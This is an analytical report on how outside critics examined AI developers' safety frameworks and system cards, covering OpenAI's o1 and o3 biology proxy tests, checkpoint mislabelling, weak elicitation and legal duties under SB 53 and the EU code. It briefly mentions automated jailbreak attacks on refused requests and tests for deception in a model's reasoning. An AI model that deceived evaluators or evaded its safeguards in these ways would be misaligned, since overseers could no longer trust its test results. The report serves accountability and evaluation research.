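# Outside critiques of AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards: what they found and how developers responded

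## What developers publish, who checks it, and how to judge a critique

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published documents about the dangers those models may pose. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is published with a particular model and describes its safety tests, their results and its safeguards. In a risk report, which is longer, the developer argues that the overall risk from its models is acceptable. Outside researchers, rating organisations, watchdog groups and journalists have criticised these documents for vague thresholds, missing evidence and weakened promises. Developers have answered some of these critics and ignored others.

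METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

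Most safety frameworks have a similar structure, which *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) divides into four parts. The developer explains how its models could lead to a catastrophe, how it gathers evidence about what they can do, which safety measures each level of ability requires, and how it will make sure it follows the framework.

### From a test score to a release

This example uses an invented developer, Larkspur, and its invented model, Heron. Larkspur's framework sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. For biology, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. Larkspur also promises to test every model with the tools a determined user would have.

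Real thresholds read much like this one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy refers to an ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's equivalent is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Such wording leaves open how much help is significant. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science is young. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell when a model has crossed one. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks. These are easier to check, but an exact number can still measure the wrong thing.

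Larkspur cannot ask students to build a weapon, so it needs a substitute test. It writes 100 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, on which practising virologists score 60. It reasons that any model able to guide a novice would score at least 50, so a model that scores lower must lack that ability. A test used this way is called a rule-out evaluation. Heron scores 38, so Larkspur concludes that Heron is below the threshold, releases it with ordinary safeguards and publishes the score in the system card.

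If the conclusion is wrong, the cause is more likely to be poor elicitation than chance. A model whose true success rate was 50 percent would score 38 or lower on 100 independent questions only about one time in a hundred. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes, through tools, prompts and repeated attempts, to bring out the best a model can do. Suppose that Larkspur asked each question once and gave Heron no tools. Someone then tests the same model with a search tool, several attempts per question and prompts written by a person who knows the subject, and Heron scores 57. In a post on third-party evaluations, OpenAI calls the set-up around a model its "harness" and says that it can change how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. The rule-out argument depends on Heron's score at its best, but 38 was its score in a poor harness.

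A score of 57 does not show that Heron has crossed the threshold, either. Answering questions about failed experiments may be much easier than guiding a novice through real ones. Larkspur has lost its reason for confidence and has not measured the danger. It can run a harder test, perhaps a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model, or it can treat Heron as if it had crossed the threshold and add safeguards.

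If Larkspur adds safeguards, the system card should give test results from before and after. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers must run both kinds of test, because the earlier one measures the dangerous capability and the later one whether the safeguards work. From the later result alone, a reader would learn little about what Heron could do for someone who got around the safeguards. If no adequate safeguard exists, the framework may require Larkspur to halt deployment or development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve real frameworks, and for halting development in eight.

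A developer therefore makes several inferences between a test score and a release, and critics mostly challenge those inferences. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how measurements become public claims in real documents. Its main example is the persuasion section of OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, where OpenAI grouped mixed findings under a medium-risk label. A risk report adds further steps, because Larkspur would have to combine its test results with evidence about its monitoring, its security and the model's behaviour, and then argue that the remaining risk is tolerable.

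### From a promise to a duty

For the first two years, developers faced little pressure besides reputation to follow their frameworks. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026 (law firm DWT, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The legislature's stated reason was that, although the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

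The act covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The requirement to "comply with" the framework means that a company can break the law by violating its own policy, and it was at the centre of a dispute over OpenAI in 2026. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card.

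Under SB 53, a developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. It sends its assessments of risk from models it uses internally to a state office, and the public has no right to see them. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is under 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the rule covers, and bad publicity may well cost more. Despite these limits, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*.

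In the European Union the duty comes from the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and give the European AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Every update includes a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Signatories also send the office a report on each model that includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

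The public receives less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. So an official in Brussels could read a sample of Heron's answers, while a researcher with the public summary might see only the figure 38.

Enforcement began a year after the rules took effect. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests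 on August 24.

### What the critics can see

Most critics work only from published material. These document-only critics include academics, bloggers, journalists, watchdog groups and raters such as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on an independent review panel. They have no obligations to the developer, and they can learn a lot. For example, anyone who compares Larkspur's framework with Heron's system card can see that the company promised tests with tools but reported a test without them.

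Outsiders cannot see whether Larkspur ran the better test and left it out. One critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, accuses the companies of weak elicitation and adds that they share too little for outsiders to tell how bad the problem is. That complaint seems fair, but the missing information also limits what the critique can conclude. A careful reader can prove from the documents that Larkspur has not shown that Heron is safe, but usually cannot prove that Heron is dangerous.

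High-access reviewers see unpublished evidence and often agree with the developer on what they will redact. METR reviewed developers' risk assessments this way in 2026. Other outsiders test the models themselves, with or without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is accompanied by a list of model evaluations. Most are labelled "Partnership", but one on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen is labelled "No company involvement". The British government's AI Security Institute has had its own evaluation team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

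Depending on a developer for access can make a reviewer less independent, since a reviewer who needs permission this year will probably need it again next year. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's arrangements would produce meaningful oversight. The choice of method involves the same trade-off between access and independence. The *Grading Rubric* recommends surveys of external researchers where independence matters most, and describes audits as the method that gives assessors access to confidential information and key staff.

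### Was the problem real, and what did the developer do?

A critique's accuracy and its effect need separate scales, because a correct critique may change nothing and even a wrong one may prompt a useful clarification.

On accuracy, a problem counts as confirmed if the developer conceded it, if later tests or events showed it was real, or if anyone can see it by comparing the documents. Heron's missing tools qualify. Other complaints are matters of judgement. A critic might say that Larkspur should have drawn its line at 35 instead of 50, and competent virologists could disagree about that without either side making a mistake. Some critiques are wrong, as when a critic says that Larkspur never tested its safeguards but the test results are in an appendix.

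A confirmed problem can still be trivial, such as a wrong date in a system card. A problem is important if correcting it would have changed the release decision, or at least how much a reader should trust that decision. The Heron problem was important because the whole argument for ordinary safeguards rested on the 38.

The scale for responses has five places on it. The table shows how each would look after a critic pointed out the missing tools.

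| Response | What Larkspur would do |
|---|---|
| Correction | Reissue Heron's system card with the score of 57 and a revised conclusion |
| Changed practice | Leave the old card alone, but test the next model with tools |
| Explanation or dispute | Publish its reasons for thinking the original test adequate, or argue that the critic misread it |
| Rewriting the rule to fit the practice | Remove the promise of tests with tools from the framework |
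| Silence | Make no public statement and no visible change |

A developer may rewrite a rule to fix it rather than evade it, since some early promises were probably bad ones. The change looks worse if the developer has already failed to meet the old rule, and worse still if it gives no reason. Silence is also hard to interpret. Larkspur may have ignored the critic, or fixed the fault privately and seen no advantage in saying so.

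Whether a critique caused a change is the hardest thing to establish. Suppose a critic complains about Heron in March and the next system card, in June, includes scores with tools. Larkspur's staff may have planned the change in January. A new legal duty may have required it, or a high-access reviewer may have asked for it in private. Frameworks also change on a schedule. SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, and signatories of the European code reassess theirs at least every twelve months. With so many revisions and critiques, some revisions will follow a critique by coincidence.

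The best evidence that a critique led to a change is a statement by the developer linking the two. A public correction, explanation or change of practice is a documented response if the developer links it to the critique. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts only specific and proportionate mitigations, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company has made public and explicitly attributed to the finding, so even a full and convincing rebuttal does not count as a response.

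Any rule of this kind will miss quiet fixes, and companies have reasons to keep fixes quiet, such as not wanting to admit a fault that a regulator might pursue. It can also give critics too much credit, because a company can easily thank an outside critic for a change it was going to make anyway. Where no statement exists, timing and detail still provide some evidence. If Larkspur corrected the exact figure that a critic had questioned, two days after the complaint, that would probably not be a coincidence. A general improvement in the next framework, six months later, would be weak evidence that anyone at the company had read the critique.

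## OpenAI's o1 system cards and the evidence on biological risk, 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, two models trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. In the *o1 System Card*, published that month, OpenAI rated both "medium" for CBRN, the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had rated GPT-4o "low" a month earlier. "Medium" was the highest rating at which OpenAI's own rules allowed a release, so the launch depended on evidence that neither model warranted a higher rating.

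OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set those rules. A model was a medium CBRN risk if it gave existing experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in making a known threat. It was a high risk if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. If OpenAI had rated o1-preview high before safeguards, it would have had to tighten security and hold the model back until safeguards brought the risk down to medium. Reducing the risk could have been difficult, since when outside testers ran automated attacks on requests that o1-preview had refused, the attacks failed only 44 percent of the time.

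### The case for "medium"

OpenAI had reasonable evidence that o1-preview helped experts. Six biologists used a version without the usual safety training for a week, and all found it significantly useful beyond what they could get from the internet. When expert judges compared written answers for accuracy, they preferred the model's answer to a human expert's 72 percent of the time. OpenAI wrote that non-experts would still lack the practical laboratory skills needed to create a biological threat, and that the models could not replace those skills.

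No novice took part in any of the biology tests described in the card. Yet the sample scorecard in OpenAI's 2023 framework included a hypothetical comparison between undergraduates who had only a search engine and undergraduates who also had the model. OpenAI had also run a study of GPT-4 with students and experts, and *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. For o1-preview, the company was developing a hands-on laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before the test was finished. In the meantime, it used three multiple-choice tests as proxies for laboratory skill.

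### Three proxies for a laboratory

That autumn, Luca Righetti examined these proxy tests in a critique written in a personal capacity. He worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which, as he disclosed, had funded two of the three tests. He asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory, and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it. Both answers had to be yes to support OpenAI's claim, as in any rule-out evaluation.

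| Test | What it covers | o1-preview's score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Finding faults in common laboratory procedures | 73–75% near-final, 81% final | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Know-how that people rarely write down | 67–69% near-final | None in the September card |
| Cloning Scenarios, 33 questions | Predicting the results of multi-step work with DNA | 36–39% near-final | About 60%, with specialist software |

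The ranges cover versions with and without safety training. The "near-final" version that OpenAI tested came from shortly before the end of training. OpenAI gave a score for the finished o1-preview only on ProtocolQA.

ProtocolQA was the clearest problem for OpenAI's claim that o1-preview could not replace laboratory skills. Righetti thought the test was at the easier end of what laboratory work demands, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence for the claim. But the finished model scored 81 percent, and FutureHouse, the research organisation that built the test, had found that experts with internet access scored about 79 percent. The difference is about two questions out of 108, which is effectively a tie. OpenAI did not mention the expert score in the system card, so readers had to find it in FutureHouse's paper.

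OpenAI wrote the tacit-knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and kept the questions private, which is understandable given the subject. There was no human score for comparison, so o1-preview's 69 percent could be a poor result or an excellent one. Righetti pointed out that widely used multiple-choice tests contain many faulty questions, so even an expert may score well below 100 percent. He also objected to OpenAI's statement that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, because the chart showed scores of 69.1 and 66.7 percent respectively.

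OpenAI's best evidence came from the Cloning Scenarios test. Random guessing would score 20 percent, so o1-preview scored about halfway between guessing and the experts. Righetti objected that FutureHouse had designed the test to measure how much a model could help professional biologists, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a beginner. Righetti also noted that the experts had software for handling DNA sequences and often spent ten minutes to an hour on a question, while the model had to answer without such tools.

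The objection about difficulty is strong, but the one about tools is weaker. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview and other models tools that included DNA software, and Righetti himself reported that this had no clear effect on their cloning scores. He also wondered whether the measurement was faulty, because four of the five models in OpenAI's chart scored exactly 39.4 percent. He thought the test had 41 questions, but OpenAI used 33, and 13 correct answers out of 33 is 39.4 percent. Several ties are not very surprising with so few possible scores.

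Another problem with all three tests is that the models took them alone. A terrorist with a chatbot would ask follow-up questions, check answers elsewhere and try again. In an earlier OpenAI test with long written answers, novices scored 20 to 30 percent with only the internet and 50 to 70 percent with both the internet and GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o by itself scored about zero on what seem to be similar questions. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between, so the comparison is uncertain, but it is at least a reason to test people and models together.

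### Why an expert-level score cannot rule a capability out

The invented company Larkspur illustrates the problem with relying on a score like 81 percent. Practising virologists scored 60 on its test. Suppose 200 models take the test, and 100 of them can guide a novice through laboratory work. Nearly all of those 100, say 95, score at least 60. But 60 of the 100 models that can't do this also reach that score, because choosing an answer from a list is easier than guiding a person.

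Of the 45 models that fall short of the expert score, only 5 are capable. A model that falls short therefore has about an 11 percent chance of being capable, down from 50 percent, which is useful reassurance. Of the 155 models that reach the score, 95 are capable, or about 61 percent. Reaching the score is therefore no evidence of safety, though it is far from proof of danger.

Other numbers would change the size of these shifts but not their direction. As long as capable models reach the expert score at least as often as incapable ones, reaching it can't be evidence that a model lacks the capability. OpenAI would have needed some other reason to think o1-preview was below the threshold.

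OpenAI did have an argument, of a sort. Pipetting and keeping cells alive are physical skills, and perhaps a beginner can't learn them from any amount of written advice. If that was the argument, the proxies hardly mattered, and OpenAI should have presented direct evidence for it. The framework also covered "meaningfully improved assistance", which a model might provide by patiently explaining why an experiment failed. Only a trial with novices could settle how much such tutoring helps.

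Righetti wrote that he could not tell from the published tests whether o1-preview was a high risk, and that he did not know whether OpenAI could either. He also credited the company with publishing enough detail for him to check, which he said other developers did not do.

### The harder tests in the December card

OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, 2024, and that month's *o1 System Card* had much better evidence on biology. The company removed the answer options from the ProtocolQA questions, so that models had to write their own answers, and had 19 scientists with PhDs take the same test. It also added an expert baseline for the tacit-knowledge test, and it added BioLP-Bench, another test of faulty laboratory procedures, which Righetti had said OpenAI should look at.

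The new results were mixed. On open-ended ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42 percent and the expert consensus scored 57 percent, and every model scored below both. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), published on January 31, put o3-mini at 23 percent, similar to o1 and o1-preview. So o1-preview, which had tied with experts on multiple-choice questions, scored roughly half as much as the median expert when it had to write the answers itself. The September card had shown no failure this clear, and the result supports the medium rating.

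The expert baseline on the tacit-knowledge test supports Righetti. The median expert scored 57 percent and the expert consensus scored 80, while o1-preview scored 67 to 69. In January OpenAI instead compared the models with an 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63 percent, and did not explain the change beside the figure. o1-preview had therefore already outscored about four in five of the experts. On BioLP-Bench it scored 36 percent, just under the published expert average of 38.4. On a new set of 350 virology questions, o1 scored 59 percent, and OpenAI added in the January card that every model it plotted scored above the human average.

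OpenAI also began to test the other way a model could reach "high", which was by helping an expert design a new threat. None of the six kinds of biology test in the September card had measured this for o1-preview. For o1, specialists from the firm Signature Science tried 34 scenarios with a version that lacked the usual safety training. They rated 22 scenarios medium, 12 low and none high.

The evidence therefore confirms Righetti's main criticism. Anyone can check it by comparing the September card with FutureHouse's expert score, and OpenAI's later baseline confirmed his suspicion about the tacit-knowledge test. The problem was important because the three proxies were the main published evidence on a question that decided whether o1-preview needed stronger safeguards. "Medium" was probably still the right rating, given how badly the models did when they had to write their own answers, but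 OpenAI seems to have settled on it before it had good evidence.

On the response scale, this is changed practice. OpenAI replaced a weak multiple-choice test with a harder one and added the baseline that Righetti had criticised it for omitting. It did not credit him or any other critic for these improvements, so they are not a documented response. They closely match his complaints, but OpenAI may well have started work on them before he published, since recruiting and testing 19 scientists takes time. It had said in September that it wanted more realistic laboratory tests. Neither the December nor the January card includes a result from the hands-on test with Los Alamos in its biology findings.

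### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

Readers soon raised a different complaint about the December card. It showed o1 doing worse than o1-preview on several tests, even though OpenAI presented o1 as the better model. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained on social media that the company had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that was worse at following instructions.

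Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had to rewrite his draft review of the card. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, he argued that OpenAI had published no proper card for the model it released, and he complained that the card left out o1 pro, a more powerful version that OpenAI sold alongside it. OpenAI had admitted in the card that its tests gave only a lower bound on what the model could do, and Mowshowitz replied that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound.

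On the morning of December 11 he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released o1 or o1 pro and how the company would handle this in the future. By the afternoon of December 13 he had received no substantive answer.

The card's text supports part of his claim. On the second page, OpenAI wrote that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models", which most readers would take to include the one on sale. It disclosed fourteen pages in, just before the dangerous-capability results, that the model tested was "a near-final, post-mitigation model", but even a careful reviewer could miss this there. It did not say how the near-final version differed from the released one.

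On December 19, OpenAI added much of the missing information to the online version of the card. It had tested the released model for refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, deception in the model's reasoning and performance in other languages. It had used the near-final checkpoint for outside red teaming and all the dangerous-capability tests. The released version followed instructions and formats better than the checkpoint, but OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

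Mowshowitz was therefore right about the dangerous-capability tests and wrong about the ordinary safety tests. He had attributed o1's lack of progress on refusals and its worse resistance to one set of jailbreaks to a checkpoint other than the released model, but those results came from the released model. He also presumed that METR had tested the final o1, although OpenAI wrote in the December card that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint.

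He was right about the more important point, and OpenAI's own figures show that the problem was worse than a labelling mistake. On a set of university-level hacking exercises, the near-final o1 solved 13 percent and o1-preview solved 25 percent. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It improved the near-final model's instruction-following before releasing o1, but published no new scores.

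Such differences had also appeared in September, when o1-preview's ProtocolQA score rose from 73 percent in the near-final version to 81 percent in the final one, and its success rate on high-school hacking exercises rose from 27 percent to 43 percent. The finished o1 very likely improved on at least some of the tests too.

Correcting this mistake probably would not have changed the release decision. Mowshowitz thought that o1 might deserve "medium" in more categories, but he would have been surprised by a "high". Since OpenAI could release a medium-risk model, slightly higher scores in hacking or autonomy would have made little difference. The mistake mattered mainly because readers had less reason to trust the decision than the card implied. With a model closer to the "high" threshold, the same mistake could lead to the release of a high-risk system.

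In its December 19 note, OpenAI corrected the card's labelling. It also answered part of the question Mowshowitz had asked eight days earlier, so the note was probably a reaction to the criticism. But OpenAI did not mention him, and other people who had publicly made the same complaint may have prompted it. OpenAI also stated in a footnote that it had launched an improved o1 on December 17, two days before the note, which the card did not cover.

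OpenAI's next system card, for o3-mini in January 2025, was clearer. It listed the checkpoints near the front and named the only tests not run on the launched model, which were red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants. OpenAI had changed its practice as well as made a correction, and it again credited no critic.

### From "medium" to a precautionary "high"

OpenAI kept o3-mini at medium for CBRN risk and gave almost the same explanation as it had for o1-preview, adding only that the models could not "yet" replace hands-on laboratory skills. In April 2025 it published a revised *Preparedness Framework*, which focused on the safeguards that more capable future models would need. By June the company was warning that it expected to rate some successors of o3 as high risk, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons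 development*. The biology results for o3 itself were open to dispute.

OpenAI gave its first high rating for biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It applied the rating and added the stricter safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In September 2024 it had been similarly unsure about o1-preview, but had treated that model as medium risk.

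This is a sensible way to handle the problem Righetti had described, that neither the public nor perhaps the company could tell whether a model had crossed the risk threshold. But it is poor evidence that he changed OpenAI's mind. The two decisions were ten months and several stronger models apart. OpenAI gave precaution as its reason and did not mention his critique. Rising capabilities alone could have led it to the same rating, especially since its 2023 framework already committed it to forecasting risks and preparing for them early.

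## Test results that did not support the safety claims, 2025

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI released o3, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic released Claude 4. Each company published test results meant to show that it understood its model's dangerous abilities and had them under control. On June 9 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the three reports in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. He objected that the companies published scores, many of them high, and drew reassuring conclusions, but mostly did not explain how the scores supported those conclusions. He did not claim to have shown that any of the models was dangerous.

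Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, the larger of the two Claude 4 models, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, so it released that model with stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It released the smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without those safeguards.

| Model and risk | Company's conclusion | Published results | What a reader would still need |
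|---|---|---|---|
| o3, biology | Close to the "high" threshold, but below it | Mixed scores against experts on four tests | The scores that would have meant "high" |
| o3, hacking | Below "high" | 59% of professional-level exercises solved; a simulated network attack failed | A pass mark |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | Below the critical level | Six multiple-choice scores | Human scores, and results from the open-ended tests |
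| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hacking | Below the critical level, but past an early warning | 4 of 12 hard challenges solved | The value of either threshold |
| Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Below the "thresholds of concern" | Many scores, some with thresholds | Which tests decided the matter |
| Claude Opus 4, hacking | No catastrophic capability | 2 of 4 network challenges solved; "generally higher performance" on three larger ones | The scores on the larger ones |

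### From the scores to the conclusions

OpenAI wrote in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known threats. If o3 had been able to give that help, it would have been a high-risk model. OpenAI requires security controls and strong safeguards against misuse before it releases such models, according to a table in its *Deep research* system card. Readers therefore need to know why o3 was on the cusp and not past it, but OpenAI did not explain.

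Stein-Perlman wrote that one of the four biology tests was close to saturation, meaning models score too high for it to distinguish between them, and that o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on the other three. The system card's results support this for two of those three. On 350 virology questions, o3 beat the human average of 40 percent, as did every OpenAI model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o. On questions about laboratory know-how, o3 outscored the 80th-percentile expert, but not the experts' consensus.

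The third test was ProtocolQA, in the harder, written-answer form that OpenAI had introduced for o1. All versions of o3 and o4-mini fell short of the expert consensus of 54 percent. Only one, a version of o3 with web access and without the usual refusals, reached the median expert's 42 percent, and OpenAI warned that online discussion of the questions might have contaminated the results. The ProtocolQA results were the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, and Stein-Perlman's summary was wrong about them.

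The test result does not settle whether o3 is high risk. A model can greatly help someone who has never run an experiment even if it is no better than the median PhD scientist at fixing one. OpenAI published no novice scores for comparison and did not say what score would have made o3 count as high risk.

OpenAI's conclusion about hacking had better support than Stein-Perlman acknowledged. He pointed out that OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level exercises but gave no pass mark, and that its research agent, Deep Research, had solved 70 percent of them. o3 solved 59 percent, with 12 attempts at each. But OpenAI had also built a simulated network for a small online shop, in which a model had to break in step by step and steal data from the shop's cloud storage. No model managed it in 30 trials, or in another 30 with a rough plan. o3 and o4-mini succeeded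 only when OpenAI gave them part of the code for a solution. o3 also failed all four hard challenges set by Pattern Labs, an outside security firm. The missing pass mark is a fault, but it probably did not affect the rating.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets private alert thresholds well below them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on May 9, placed Gemini below the critical level in biology because the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Specialists reached this view by reading the model's answers to open-ended questions, but Google published no scores or examples from their work. Google also published a chart of six multiple-choice tests, which included scores for earlier Gemini models but not for people.

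Google wrote that those tests cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attacker to cause severe harm. Readers can therefore take reassurance from a low score but learn little from a high one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on all six tests. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google thought the model was less capable than a human expert, or safe even if it was more capable.

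He accepted that Gemini's published hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, but objected that Google gave no figure for either threshold. A later version solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 4, and Google still judged it to be below the critical level. Without a published number, outsiders cannot tell whether 8 would have been too many.

Anthropic published more about its biology tests than the other two developers, including thresholds for many of them, so critics had more to criticize. It mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which results led it to decide that Sonnet 4 could go without stricter safeguards. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous. Anthropic had written about the earlier Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a group of biology tests, valid for ruling out danger.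 It reported LAB-Bench results for Claude 4 without repeating this warning.

One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons risk may have been impossible to reach. In a trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using Claude. The internet-only group scored 25 percent, and Anthropic would have seen "significant additional risk" if access to the model had multiplied that score by five. That would require a score of 125 percent, which would be impossible if scores were capped at 100 percent. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, pointed this out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and added that the threshold could make sense if scores could exceed 100 percent. Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores.

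Anthropic's evidence on hacking was weaker. It called performance on three simulated networks a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 may well have passed all three.

These gaps are confirmed, since anyone can see them by reading the documents. The companies may still have had better reasons in private. Google's specialists presumably wrote up what they found, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the o3 results before the release. Stein-Perlman acknowledged in a footnote that some of the companies' odd choices might be justified. The biology gaps mattered most, because a different conclusion on biology would have meant stricter safeguards for o3 and Sonnet 4.

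### How much the set-up changes a score

Stein-Perlman also thought the scores themselves were too low, because the companies had done a poor job of eliciting the models' capabilities. He admitted that outsiders could not study this systematically and that he had picked his examples to make the point.

One such result involves RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that each take a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 means the model matched a good human-written solution. On a subset of these problems, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, which created the benchmark, had measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

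Anthropic noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He may be right, but Google's experience with the same benchmark suggests that part of the gap could have another cause.

According to Stein-Perlman, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and later changed it to about 0.72. DeepMind had recalculated the same model's score to count several attempts at each problem. In its May 9 card, Google gave the new score as 0.73 and described the change as a correction that used METR's methodology. Anthropic's 0.21 and METR's 0.51 may therefore differ partly because the two organisations counted attempts differently, not only because one ran the model better.

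Counting repeated attempts can easily make this much difference. Suppose a model solves a task 15 percent of the time. If its attempts are independent, it has about a 27 percent chance of failing eight in a row (0.85 to the eighth power), and so about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is an illustration, not DeepMind's calculation. RE-Bench gives partial scores, and real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again.

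Whether a test should count one attempt or the best of several depends on whether the user can tell which attempt worked. An engineer who wants a faster training script can run eight versions and keep the fastest. Someone trying to grow a virus cannot easily tell which of eight sets of instructions is correct, and finding out might take weeks. So for AI research tasks, Stein-Perlman was right to object that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten, because it expected that a model that succeeded a tenth of the time could easily be improved. Such a model would pass a ten-try test about 65 percent of the time.

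Google made its correction a month before the review appeared, so it was not responding to the review. The correction was also incomplete, because Google changed the figure and the chart but left in a sentence that put Gemini at roughly 10 to 30 percent of human expert performance. Google also continued to cite the model's "poor median performance" as evidence that Gemini could not speed up AI research much, although the median matters little to someone who can keep the best of several attempts. Google later reported that Gemini's best solutions scored 50 to 125 percent as high as the best expert solutions, but it still placed the model below the critical level.

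Meta provides the most extreme example. It tested whether language models could exploit flaws in software. The models scored low, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Other researchers repeated the tests but let the models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman agreed that the model had no dangerous hacking ability, but Meta's method would have led to the same conclusion about a model that did. In the next version of its tests, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but used the same method again. For its Llama 4 models, Meta said it had tested for biological and cyber threats, but it published no results.

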